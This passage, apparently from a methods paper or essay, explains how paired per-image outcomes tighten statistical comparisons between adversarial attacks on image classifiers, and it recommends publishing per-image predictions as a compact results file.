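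Paired outcomes also make comparisons between attacks more precise. Suppose two attacks succeed on 300 and 330 of the same 1,000 images. If only the first succeeds on 10 images and only the second on 40, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. If those counts are 185 and 215 instead, the success rates are the same, but the margin is about 3.9 points and the difference could easily be chance.

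Publishing the predictions is the simplest way to provide most of this. For each image and target, a file could list the true label and the target's predictions for the clean image, the perturbed image and the image with matched noise. For 50,000 ImageNet photographs and one target, the file would take up about 400 kilobytes. Readers could then calculate every classification measure discussed here except those that need the source's output or a chosen label. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* comes close by releasing its 240,000 perturbed images and the results for every pair of detectors.
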